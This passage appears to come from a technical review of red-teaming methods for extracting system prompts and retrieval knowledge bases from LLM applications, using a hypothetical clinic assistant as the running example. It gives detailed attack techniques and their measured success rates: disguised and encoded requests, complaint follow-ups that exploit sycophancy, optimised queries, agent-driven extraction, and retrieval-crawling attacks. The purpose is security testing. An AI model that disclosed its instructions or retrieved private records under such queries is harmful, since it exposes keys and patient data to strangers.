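| Attack success rate, if every reply is informative | 50 / 50 | 100% |

The attack succeeded every time, but 92% of the knowledge base was not extracted. Reporting only one of these results would mislead readers.

Retrieval effectiveness measures how efficiently the attacker extracts content, not how much they extract. The clinic's plan allows 1,000 messages for the knowledge base, which would retrieve 4,000 chunks, including repeats. Even if the team recovered all 1,000 chunks in the knowledge base, its retrieval effectiveness could not exceed 0.25. The 50-query exercise scores 0.60 with only 12% coverage. Comparing effectiveness between tests therefore makes sense only when their query budgets are the same.

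The choice of target matters as much. Suppose the team wants only 30 letters about other patients, and six of them are among the 120 chunks. Retrieval effectiveness drops to 6 / 200, or 0.03, even though the team has exposed a fifth of the letters.

To compute reproduction effectiveness when an attack makes the model list its chunks one by one, Qi and colleagues score each chunk against its own part of the reply. When the reply is a single paragraph that blends the chunks, they join all the chunks into one text and compute a single score. If the formula is read literally, it then divides that score by the number of chunks, so with four chunks the result can't exceed 0.25. A blended answer would therefore look much less revealing than a list, even if it contained the same facts.

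The attack success rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if the judge calls the reply informative and the search returned at least one target chunk. When the target is the entire knowledge base and the search always returns four chunks, every query meets the retrieval condition. If a patient asks how long to fast and gets a helpful answer, that query would count as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues intend the retrieval condition to rule out invented answers, but the model may have answered from its training even when a target chunk was in the context. For the clinic, it would be more useful to count the queries whose replies disclosed something from a list of protected chunks.

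### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

All these scores require the original text, which an outsider doesn't have. Outsiders usually repeat the request and compare the answers to check whether the model invented the prompt.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 commercial models with an automated attacker. They calculated a consistency score for each model by averaging two embedding similarities, one between replies to the same technique used twice and the other between replies to different techniques. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached it. The number of successes depends heavily on the cut-off, since only 30 models reached 0.80 and only 19 reached 0.85.

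They also have evidence that consistency indicates accuracy. In tests where they knew the real prompt, consistency and similarity to that prompt had a correlation of 0.94. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. For part of the coding tool Claude Code, their extraction had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered from the software package.

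This supports using agreement as a clue, but it doesn't prove that a given extraction is real. If a model has learned a standard description of itself in training, it will repeat that description however it is asked. Zheng and colleagues' worked example compares two replies in which an assistant says that it is helpful, harmless and honest and that it declines harmful or illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.891, about the same as the match with Grok's published prompt, yet nearly any assistant could have written either reply.

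Other results in the study support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one in repeated attempts. A real system prompt is unlikely to credit a rival company, so those statements probably came from training data. Zheng and colleagues classify only 2% of the extractions as verbatim and 68% as basic identity and generic guidelines. The verbatim one came from Grok, so their check against a published prompt used the model most open about its instructions.

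They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Some of those models may have had no hidden system prompt, in which case they would have invented their answers, even consistent ones. The correlation of 0.94 can't rule this out, because it comes from tests in which a real prompt existed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a public original, their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

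Another check is to compare copies of a prompt extracted by different people. Lin and colleagues audited 88 prompts from six public repositories, whose maintainers said they repeated extractions in separate chats. For each prompt, Lin and colleagues looked for the same product in the other repositories and calculated overlap as 2 × matching characters / total characters in both copies. They found a match in another repository for 50 of the 88 prompts. The overlap was above 70% for 22 of them, including eight at 99% or more.

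Low overlap doesn't mean a copy is fake. One repository's copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the longer copy included full tool descriptions. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60%. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt, taken on different dates with different tools, overlapped by 26.1%. High overlap is better evidence, but only if the copies are independent. Eight nearly identical pairs could mean that people extracted the same text separately, or that one maintainer copied another's file.

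Details that a model could not guess are more convincing than general agreement. If an odd function name or a limit of 10:40 comes up in separate chats, it is hard to explain as a standard self-description. An outsider can also test a claimed rule by trying to trigger it. If the underlying model is available without the application, the outsider can ask it the same questions. Anything it says both with and without the application probably didn't come from the application's prompt.

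### Why one key can outweigh a style guide

The clinic's system prompt and tool descriptions total 2,000 tokens. Suppose that 500 of these are advice on tone, and that a developer has put a 20-token key to the appointment system in a tool description. One attack recovers 90% of the advice, or 450 tokens, which is 22.5% of the full text. Another recovers only the key, which is 1% of the text. The second leak could do more harm despite being shorter, because the key might let a stranger read every patient's appointments, whereas a competitor could use the advice to sound reassuring.

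Qi and colleagues partly fix this when they compare ways of storing documents. They count the pieces of key private information that the search retrieves and divide by the number of tokens retrieved, so filler text no longer raises the score. But each piece counts the same, whether it is a patient's first name or a password.

A team can avoid this by listing the protected items before the test, rating how much harm each would cause if extracted, and choosing a score to suit each. For advice on tone, a paraphrase is as useful to a competitor as the original, so a judge or an embedding score is appropriate. A key works only if every character is right, so it needs exact match, but a near miss still matters. An attacker who has 39 of a key's 40 characters, and knows which position is missing and that keys use only letters and digits, can complete it in at most 62 guesses.

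## How do red teams get a model to disclose its system prompt?

A tester can simply ask the model for its system prompt. Developers train models to refuse that request, so testers disguise it, ask for the answer in encoded form, or work towards it over several messages. They can also use software to search for requests that work, or infer the system prompt from the model's answers to ordinary questions.

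### Why hand-written requests can work

In a direct request, the red team asks the model to repeat the text that came before the question. Quoting from the context is part of the model's normal work, so it can refuse only if it recognises that it should not disclose this particular text.

A disguised request asks for the system prompt as part of another task, such as translating the text above, rearranging it as a table or completing technical documentation. According to Zheng and colleagues, such requests succeed because a model trained to refuse a plain request for its instructions may not refuse one in an unfamiliar form. Testers can also give a reason for the request, for example that they are auditing the clinic's software. The model's training to be helpful then conflicts with the rule to keep the prompt confidential.

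Red teams can also ask the model to encode its system prompt, which can get the text past a filter that searches replies for sentences from the prompt. But if the model makes a mistake in the encoding, the tester gets a damaged copy.

A tester can spread the request over several turns, starting with a harmless question. She might ask the clinic's assistant which topics it covers, then which questions it passes to staff, then how it decides a case is urgent. Each answer becomes part of the context, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. No single message asks for the system prompt, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect.

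### Early tests of asking once and asking again

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how well direct requests extract system prompts. They wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into another 100. They then gave 11 models a total of 853 known prompts to hide, one at a time. For each prompt, they sent all 105 requests, each in a new conversation, except that they sent GPT-4 only the 15 most effective requests to save money.

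An attacker who tries many ways of extracting a system prompt gets many different replies and doesn't know which is right. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on 16,000 earlier extractions to estimate how much of the system prompt a reply contained, given the other replies for the same system prompt. They took the reply with the highest estimate as the attacker's guess. When that estimate was at least 90%, more than 90% of the guesses were correct on five models, and about 80% were correct on a sixth, Alpaca-7B.

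A guess counted as correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that measure, the attack recovered 68% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B. GPT-4 and the Llama-2 chat models used role tags, which evidently gave little protection. But the prompts were easy to extract, because most were ordinary task descriptions and user requests, so few can have included a rule against disclosure, and the 200 from shared ChatGPT conversations were at most 256 tokens long.

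For live products, Zhang and colleagues asked for the system prompt in another language and translated the response back. They chose languages such as Finnish and Japanese, which share few words with English, so that a filter for English sentences would probably miss the leak. A request in Japanese got Microsoft's Bing Chat to return what seemed to be its whole prompt, apart from translation errors.

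*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-message attack tested on ten models. The target application answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine, and its context contained instructions and two retrieved documents of about 100 words each. In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request to print the text above. In the second, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten to do this and repeated the request. The complaint exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects.

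The first message succeeded 17.7% of the time and the second 86.2%. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so a team would have ranked it the safest of the ten models after one message but among the worst after two. The one exception was Google's Gemini on medical questions, which leaked in 29% of first replies and 3% of second ones.

Agarwal and colleagues counted an attack as a success even if it leaked only the documents and not the instructions. Their breakdown by type of leak implies that the instructions leaked in about 9% of first replies and 79% of second replies. The figures for first replies may be too high, because in a small sample that people checked by hand, only 64% of the leaks flagged in first replies were real, compared with 96% in second replies. The true increase between first and second replies may therefore be larger than reported.

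They also ran a smaller test to find out which part of the attack mattered.

| First message | Second message | Success at the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Complaint only | 21.0% |
| Question only | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request only | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and request | 86.5% |

Adding a complaint that the model had ignored an earlier request raised the success rate of a repeated request by 39 percentage points. The complaint worked much better when the tester had actually made the request before, possibly because the model could then find it in the conversation. All ten models tested are now old, but the result is a good reason to send at least one follow-up after every refusal.

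### Asking for a format or a code

A newer test suggests that the format of the answer can matter as much as persistence. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details such as keys. They kept the 46 that direct questions failed to extract. They then asked for the system instruction using the same sentence each time, changing only the format they requested. They left out any format that a model couldn't produce in a harmless trial. A separate model judged whether each reply disclosed anything.

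The table gives results for nine of the 13 formats. TOML and YAML are common formats for settings files, and a gitignore file lists files for a version-control program to skip. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

| Requested format | Average success over seven models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOML | 77% | 53% | 91% |
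| YAML | 75% | 50% | 96% |
| Gitignore file | 67% | 29% | 91% |
| JSON | 53% | 24% | 69% |
| Leetspeak | 44% | 13% | 72% |
| ROT13 | 23% | 3% | 63% |
| Base64 | 13% | 4% | 26% |
| Morse code | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| Emoji | 9% | 0% | 21% |

Sahu and colleagues conclude that models treat a request for a settings file as a harmless formatting job. This fits the high leak rates for TOML and YAML but doesn't explain why GPT-4.1-mini leaked in 96% of tests with YAML and only 24% with JSON, also a common settings format. The exact wording also mattered, as asking for TOML comments, for example, worked consistently better than asking for TOML. The low rates for Base64 and Morse code may partly reflect failed encoding, since a model that can encode a short trial text may still make mistakes with a longer one.

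These percentages probably overstate the risk to a key, because the judge counted any partial or paraphrased disclosure as a leak, even if the reply didn't contain the key. Sahu and colleagues also describe the direct questions as asking for the protected details, whereas the attacks asked for the system instruction. Some of the increase over direct questions may therefore come from that change rather than from the format.

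The Mistral, Microsoft and IBM models also appear to have been tested on fewer than 46 system prompts. Their reported rates fit sets of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, so each leak changes their results by about three percentage points. Sahu and colleagues chose models that do not rely on a long reasoning stage, and a model that reasons about a request before answering might detect the disguise more often.

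### Searching for a query on stand-in models

Hand-written requests are limited to what people think of trying. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses software to search for a query instead. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, which an outsider doesn't have for a commercial application, so the attacker runs it on an open model with a few stand-in system prompts and hopes the resulting query also works on the target.

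1. The attacker starts with a query of 8 to 16 random tokens.
2. The software calculates how likely the stand-in is to answer the query by reciting the first 30 or 50 tokens of its system prompt.
3. For each position in the query, it estimates which replacement tokens would make the recitation more likely. It then tests the best candidates in full and makes the single most useful change.
4. It repeats this until no change helps, then extends the goal by another 30 or 50 tokens, until the goal covers the whole prompt.
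5. The attacker sends the finished query to the target.

The quantity that the software tries to reduce is a loss. For one stand-in prompt with tokens e₁, e₂ and so on, and a goal of t tokens, it is

L = −(1/t) × [log P(e₁) + log P(e₂) + … + log P(eₜ)]

where P(eᵢ) is the probability that the stand-in produces token i correctly, given the system prompt, the query and the tokens it has already copied. The software adds up this loss over all the stand-in prompts. Starting with the opening tokens makes sense because copying tends to sustain itself once a reply contains the first words of the prompt.

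The formula also helps explain why long prompts are harder to copy exactly. If a query gets each token right with probability 0.999, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.999⁹⁷, or about 91%, for a 97-token prompt, but only 30% for the clinic's 1,200-token prompt.

Hui and colleagues tried the attack on 50 applications on Poe, a site that hosts chatbots. They chose applications with public system prompts, which averaged 97 tokens, so that they could check the results. They sent each application four queries developed on Llama-2, each of which took about two hours to find on one graphics processor. They then compared the replies in pairs and kept the longest text that two replies shared. This recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, compared with 42% for a single query and 20% for the hand-written requests of Zhang and colleagues.

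The optimised wording may not fully explain the results. Hui and colleagues also asked for replies with slight, reversible alterations, in case a filter was checking for the original text. They say this raised the share of prompts that appeared somewhere in the recovered text by about 50 percentage points. With four queries that share was 72%, so without the alterations it might have been about 22%, close to the 24% for hand-written requests. A fairer comparison would have used the same alterations with the hand-written requests.

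The queries transferred better between models than between kinds of prompt. Queries developed on Llama-2 recovered at least 92% of a set of role-playing prompts from three other open models. But when the stand-in prompts lacked the worked examples that the target prompts contained, success could fall to 23%, so an attacker needs a fair idea of what the target prompt looks like. Exact recovery also fell from 97% when Llama-2 searched for the most likely reply to 56% when it chose its tokens partly at random, as commercial assistants normally do.

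### An agent that learns which techniques to use

Zheng and colleagues' attacker, JustAsk, is a code agent, a model that can write and run programs and use tools. It talks to the target directly through an ordinary chat interface, without a stand-in for it. Zheng and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of 14 techniques that take one message and 14 patterns that take several. The agent has up to 20 attempts to learn which techniques work on a particular target.

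After each attempt, the agent gives every technique s a score and uses the one with the highest:

score(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is how often the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for techniques with few attempts. Suppose that after ten attempts, one technique has worked in four of eight tries and another has failed twice. Their scores are 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The agent therefore tries the second one again, since two failures are only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

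This is a standard rule for balancing new options against proven ones, but it needs many attempts to work well. The textbook version tries every option once before repeating any, so with 28 techniques and 20 attempts, the agent would not finish the first round. Yet in a test on Claude Sonnet 4, the full system reached a similarity of 0.87 to the real prompt within five attempts, while random choice reached 0.76. The rule can hardly explain such an early advantage. The agent also reasons about which technique suits the target, which may explain it.

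On the same model, a plain request scored 0.80 within three attempts, ahead of JustAsk at 0.76, and fell behind only when both had more attempts. These scores overstate how well every method would work in a real attack, because they give the similarity of the best attempt, which a real attacker couldn't identify.

In a separate comparison on six other models, with three runs on each, JustAsk did better than the same agent without the techniques on five models. The gain was larger than the variation between runs on only two of them, Qwen 72B and Llama 4 Scout.

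When no original prompt was available, the agent judged its recoveries by the consistency score, which measures agreement between replies, with a cut-off of 0.7. Recoveries from all 41 commercial models met the cut-off, although most of the recovered text was generic. The agent also used this score to decide which techniques had succeeded, so it could learn to prefer techniques that produce stable answers, whether or not those answers are true.

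| Type of model | Number | Average turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only as a service | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open, with downloadable weights | 23 | 2.4 |
| Community versions of open models | 6 | 1.3 |

A single message asking the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41 models. The other eight needed several turns, and some of their replies may not be real extractions. Claude Opus 4.5 counted as a success even though it described its principles but denied having a document it could quote, and in one reply called the tester's appeal to compliance rules manipulative. The longest sequence, against GPT-5.2-codex, took 11 messages to get a detailed answer. The final messages asked for a complete template as a fictional example, so the model may have made up its answer.

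### Recovering the outline first

Li and colleagues showed that longer system prompts and hidden reasoning both make extraction harder. They tested one older attack, the direct requests that Liang and colleagues had used, on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity.

| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role and a tone |
| 2 | 250 | A role, with formatting rules or tools |
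| 3 | 500 | A role, formatting rules, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same as level 3, with protections against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | Real prompts from commercial services |

The extracted text became gradually less similar to the original from level 1 to level 5 on all five measures. Length may not be the only cause, because level 4 adds defences and level 5 switches from artificial prompts to real ones.

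Li and colleagues then had the model write its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, and showed the attacker only the final answer. The attack did worse again, as one would expect, since the attacker couldn't see anything leaked in the reasoning. An attack that worked on a bare chatbot in 2023 may therefore fail on a product with a long prompt and hidden reasoning, but a newer method may still extract the prompt.

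Their own attack, ExtraHerO, is meant for such products. It starts with a general template of what system prompts contain and uses its first queries to find the outline of the target's prompt. At the clinic, the outline might consist of the assistant's role, its appointment tools, the rules for urgent cases and the format of its replies. The attack then works on one part at a time. One model writes a query, and another reads the reply, updates a draft of that part and notes what is still missing. The first model uses the note to write the next query. Finally, the software joins the drafts into one prompt.

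A third component decides when to stop. It calculates how much each draft grows,

growth = tokens that are new in this draft / distinct tokens in the previous draft

and measures how similar each note is to the one before. If the notes barely change and growth stays below a threshold, the attack has probably learned what it can about that part. The best threshold in tests was 0.15, so adding 10 tokens to a draft of 200, a growth of 0.05, would count as too little. If the notes barely change but the draft keeps growing quickly, the target is probably inventing text, and the attack starts again from a different angle.

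Li and colleagues compared ExtraHerO with five earlier attacks on GPT-4o, using the same 150 prompts. Its average embedding similarity was 75.1 out of 100, compared with 62.6 for the best earlier attack. It recovered an average of 31% of the structural keywords, such as tool names and defined rules, while the best earlier attack recovered 20%. Its word overlap was slightly lower than that of the best earlier attack, which suggests that it recovers an accurate description more often than a copy. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

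The outline contributed less than one would expect from the attack's design. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the attack, refining queries from notes raised keyword recovery from 1% to 17% on its own. Adding the outline without the stopping component lowered it to 14%. Using all three components raised it to 21%.

The six agents in the study also ran on GPT-4o, but they operated a phone, browser or desktop computer by looking at the screen. Li and colleagues put the attack text on a web page the agent would view, then read what it typed in response. The earlier attacks recovered no keywords in most cases.

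| Agent | Platform | Keywords, ExtraHerO | Keywords, best earlier attack | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 77% | 0% | 8.1 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 33% | 7% | 17.1 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 27% | 27% | 14.6 |
| SeeAct | Web | 4% | 0% | 9.6 |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 35% | 9% | 23.0 |
| UFO | Desktop | 17% | 3% | 6.7 |

The average gain in similarity is 13.2 points by these figures but 12.2% in the abstract. The results for PRSA, an earlier attack, may also contain a copying error, because they are identical for MobileAgent and SeeAct on all six measures. SeeAct's keyword score is low because its tool descriptions are very long and repetitive, and ExtraHerO recovered a short summary of them.

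### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

An attacker can sometimes learn about a system prompt without getting the model to disclose it, because the prompt changes how the assistant answers. If the clinic's assistant offers an urgent appointment for chest pain but not for a sore throat, a patient learns something about its rules for urgent cases.

Output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024, automates this kind of inference. It asks the target a few fixed questions and gives the answers to a separate inversion model, which is trained to write the system prompt that probably produced them. The questions need not mention instructions, so a rule against disclosing the prompt gives the target no reason to refuse them. A filter that checks the answers for the prompt's original wording won't catch the attack either.

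Output2prompt misses most of a prompt's details. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, it used four questions and recovered only 0.3% of the structural keywords. Its embedding similarity was 41.0, the lowest of the six attacks. It recovered no keywords from five of the six agents and 4% from the sixth. The inversion model works from the answers to the chosen questions, which give no evidence of a rule that never affects them or of a tool's exact name. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned output2prompt as carefully as their own. Even so, output2prompt seems much better suited to copying an assistant's general behaviour than to stealing a key.

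### Which method should a red team use?

The methods differ in what the attacker needs and how many messages the target receives. The results in this table come from different models, prompts and definitions of success, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Messages to the target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Chat access | 105 per prompt, or 15 for GPT-4 | 68–95% of prompts recovered almost in full |
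| Request and complaint (Agarwal and colleagues) | Chat access | 2 | 86% leaked instructions or documents |
| Request for TOML (Sahu and colleagues) | Chat access | 1 | 53–91% disclosed something, depending on the model |
| PLeak | Chat access, an open model and a graphics processor | 4 | 68% of short prompts recovered exactly |
| JustAsk | Chat access and a code agent | Up to 20 attempts, some with several messages | Consistent answers from all 41 models, mostly of unknown accuracy |
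| ExtraHerO | Chat access or a page the agent will view, and models to write and analyse queries | Repeated rounds for each part of the outline | 31% of keywords on GPT-4o |
| Output2prompt | Ordinary answers and an inversion model | 4 in Li and colleagues' tests | 0.3% of keywords on GPT-4o |

Zheng and colleagues compared methods more directly by giving four models the same 1,168-token system prompt and allowing each method three attempts to extract it. One of the methods was Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of hand-written requests from 2024. They scored the extracted text by its embedding similarity to the real prompt.

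| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Output2prompt | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that JustAsk's score varied least and was the highest on GPT-4o, the hardest target. But Raccoon's older catalogue of requests scored far higher on two models and was level on a third. The test used only one hidden prompt, so the small differences on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mean little. JustAsk can also use Raccoon's requests as extra techniques, and a red team can combine the two by starting with the catalogue and using an agent when the catalogue fails.

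The clinic's team has 1,000 messages for the system prompt and tool descriptions. It makes sense to use most of them on direct requests and on requests for different formats and languages, which take few messages to repeat. A request followed by a complaint takes two messages, so the planned 50 tries would use 100. Fifty tries of an 11-message sequence would use 550, more than half the total. The team could run only ten tries of the sequence, using 110 messages, but might then miss one that works 10% of the time.

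## How do red teams recover a knowledge base through retrieval?

Unlike the system prompt, the clinic's knowledge base reaches the model only four chunks at a time, so a red team has to send hundreds of queries to recover it. Each query has to retrieve chunks the team hasn't seen and get the model to reproduce them.

### A query in two parts

Qi and colleagues divide an extraction query into information and a command. The information is text that steers the search towards chunks on the same subject. The command is an instruction to reproduce the retrieved chunks. To reach the clinic's letters about heart patients, a tester might write two sentences in the style of a cardiology letter, then ask for a copy of the passages supplied with the question. Testers change the information with every query but usually keep the same command.

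A query needs both the information and the command to extract much text. If it contains only the information, the model answers normally and may use just one sentence from the four retrieved chunks. If it contains only the command, the retriever returns whichever four chunks happen to resemble a request for copying, and it returns the same ones every time.

The information and the command in a query can also interfere with each other, because the application normally computes a single embedding for the whole message. If a tester adds the same 40-word command to 10 new words of information each time, four fifths of every query is identical, which pulls the searches towards the same chunks. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that this can prevent queries with long, elaborate commands from reaching unseen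 documents.

Qi and colleagues compared four styles of command. Detailed, step-by-step copying instructions drew informative replies most often, followed by role-play and then a plain request to repeat the context. The least successful style began the plain request with an order to ignore earlier instructions, which often triggered the model's refusal training. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more faithfully than two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the commercial models' greater ability to follow instructions.

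### What random retrieval would recover

The attacker's goal is to recover as many different chunks as possible within the query budget. An attacker who wants only some of the chunks, such as the clinic's 30 letters about other patients, also has a reason to avoid the rest. Qi and colleagues write this goal as

score = coverage of the wanted chunks − λ × coverage of the other chunks

where λ sets how much the attacker minds collecting irrelevant text. Suppose λ is 0.5. A set of queries that recovers 40% of the letters and 40% of everything else scores 0.20, while a more selective set that recovers 30% of the letters and 10% of everything else scores 0.25. When the attacker wants the whole knowledge base, the second term disappears.

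As a baseline for what a given number of queries could achieve, suppose each query returned 4 of the clinic's 1,000 chunks at random. The probability of missing a particular chunk would be 0.996 for one query and 0.996^T for T queries, so the expected coverage after T queries is 1 − 0.996^T.

| Queries sent | Expected coverage | New chunks from the next query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 250 | 63% | 1.5 |
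| 500 | 87% | 0.5 |
| 748 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.07 |

The theoretical minimum of 250 queries would recover less than two thirds of the collection, because queries increasingly return chunks the attacker already has. When only one chunk is left, finding it takes another 250 queries on average.

### Why real retrieval repeats itself more

A similarity search is much more likely to return some chunks than others. The clinic's general leaflet on blood tests is close to many questions, while a letter about a rare disorder is close to few. Suppose half of the chunks have a 0.7% chance of appearing in each search and the other half 0.1%. The average is still 0.4%, but expected coverage after 250 queries drops from 63% to 52%, and after 748 queries from 95% to 76%. Any such unevenness lowers coverage, because the extra retrievals of popular chunks are mostly repeats.

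The earliest attacks, TGTB and PIDE, drew on a fixed supply of text and took no account of what earlier queries had recovered. TGTB took its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and PIDE used questions from WikiQA, a public dataset. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) note in *SNAPRAG* that such attacks often produce many duplicates.

He and colleagues tested these attacks on a knowledge base of 1,000 medical dialogues, with ten retrieved for each query. If those ten were drawn at random, 100 queries would recover 63% of the dialogues and 300 would recover 95%. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the replies, TGTB recovered only 15.0% after 100 queries and 23.6% after 300, and PIDE recovered 12.4% and 19.3%. DeepSeek-V3 refused none of these queries, so refusals don't explain the gap. Imperfect copying may explain some of it, because a dialogue counted as recovered only if the extracted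 text differed from the original by no more than about a tenth of its characters.

### DGEA moves away from what it has seen

Red teams can recover more of a knowledge base by asking for something unlike the chunks they already have. The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), from 2024, does this directly with embeddings.

1. The software computes embeddings for all the chunks recovered so far.
2. It searches for a target embedding as far from them as possible.
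3. It swaps tokens in a draft query, keeping the changes that bring the query's embedding closer to the target.
4. The attacker adds the command, sends the query and returns to the first step with any new chunks.

The resulting query is usually a string of unrelated tokens that no patient would type. Because the attack has to calculate embeddings the way the target does, it assumes the attacker knows which embedding model the target uses. Coşğun and colleagues therefore don't count it as a black-box attack.

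He and colleagues argue that moving away from the chunks already seen is the wrong strategy. An embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, and in a space with so many dimensions most points are nearly the same distance from one another. A point far from the seen chunks is probably far from the unseen ones too. Strings of unrelated tokens make this worse, because their embeddings lie far from those of natural text. The search always returns the nearest chunks, however distant, which the attacker may well already have.

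Their results support the argument. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, DGEA recovered 11.6% of the dialogues after 100 queries and 16.1% after 300, while TGTB recovered more using arbitrary web text.

### RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG follow what they find

RAG-Thief, also from 2024, builds new queries from text it has already recovered. It gives a stolen chunk to a language model on the attacker's side and asks the model to write what might come next. That continuation becomes the information in the next query. The attack stores everything it recovers in a long-term memory and keeps recent chunks in a short-term memory, from which it chooses the next chunk to continue.

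This seems well suited to documents that the developer has split into chunks. If one of the clinic's chunks ends halfway through a procedure for handling test results, a plausible next paragraph will resemble the chunk that follows. The helper's guess only needs to be close enough in subject and style. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, RAG-Thief recovered 26.0% of the dialogues after 100 queries and 44.7% after 300, nearly twice as much as TGTB.

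This attack can get stuck if the helper keeps continuing text on one subject, because the search then keeps returning the same chunks. Pirates of the RAG, another attack from 2024, collects topics, called anchors, from the replies. It has a helper model write queries about them and updates their relevance as results come in. At the clinic, a leaflet on fasting might mention diabetes, and a query about diabetes might bring up a letter that mentions kidney disease, which could then be the topic of another query.

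He et al. tested whether an attack should keep searching near the documents it has found or search elsewhere. Their attack, SECRET, starts with random passages of public text. When a passage retrieves a new document, SECRET uses a helper model to blend that document with elements of an unrelated passage, producing a query that is close to the document but not identical to it. When these queries stop finding anything new, SECRET returns to random passages. In a test on GPT-4o mini with 300 queries and the same command throughout, random passages alone recovered 32.5% of the dialogues, exploring around earlier discoveries recovered 42.0%, and alternating between the two recovered 52.2%.

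That is still little more than half of what random draws would recover. The documents seem to form clusters, and an attack has to both search each cluster thoroughly and find the next one.

### IKEA asks ordinary questions

IKEA, the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack from 2025, asks natural questions without commanding the application to reveal its context. A helper model lists varied topics that suit the application and writes a question about one of them. A useful reply makes IKEA more likely to choose that topic and similar ones again, while a refusal or a reply with nothing relevant makes it less likely to choose that topic. IKEA continues in a promising area until the answers become repetitive or the application blocks it.

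At the clinic, IKEA's queries would look like a patient's questions about fasting, then about tablets to avoid before a scan, then about how long results take. Each answer would state a few facts from the retrieved chunks in the assistant's own words. The attacker would learn the substance of the clinic's procedures but recover almost none of the original sentences. That might be enough for a competitor, but not for someone who wants the exact text of a patient's letter.

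The two kinds of recovery differed widely in tests of a related attack, RAGCrawler, which maps the facts and relationships it has learned and asks about the parts it has covered least. Coşğun and colleagues gave it 1,000 queries against each of five knowledge bases. The searches behind its useful answers retrieved between 38% and 84% of the passages, but at most 1% of the passages appeared in the replies in close to their original wording. The higher figures probably overstate what an attacker would learn, because they count every passage retrieved for a useful answer, including those the answer didn't use.

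### A benchmark of six attacks

Researchers had tested these attacks with different data, models and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks under the same conditions. They used four datasets, which contained medical dialogues, emails from the energy company Enron, questions about the Harry Potter books and entries about Pokémon. They also varied the embedding model, the model that wrote the replies and the way of storing documents.

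Besides DGEA and IKEA, the benchmark includes CopyBreak, from the same paper as RAG-Thief. CopyBreak alternates between distant subjects and text that might come before or after a recovered chunk. The other three attacks choose their information at random. All the attacks except IKEA used the same command, so differences in what the search returned for those attacks came from the information.

The main score for this stage is retrieval effectiveness, given here out of 100. It measures efficiency, not coverage. The table gives averages over the four datasets with no defence in place. For the last column, Qi and colleagues made each query differ from earlier queries as well as from the chunks already found.

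| Attack | Source of the information | Original | With varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A model asked repeatedly for a random sentence | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Random tokens | Tokens strung together | 20.3 | 25.1 |
| IKEA | Natural questions about topics | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| CopyBreak | Distant subjects and neighbouring text | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| Random embeddings | Tokens chosen to match embeddings of Wikipedia text | 56.9 | 71.8 |
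| DGEA | Tokens chosen to be far from recovered chunks | 60.9 | 67.2 |

The three random attacks show how hard it is to write random queries. A model asked repeatedly for a random sentence produces similar sentences, so the search returns the same chunks. Random tokens vary more, but they don't resemble natural text and also tend to retrieve the same few chunks. Sampling embeddings from real Wikipedia sentences worked far better because those sentences covered many subjects.

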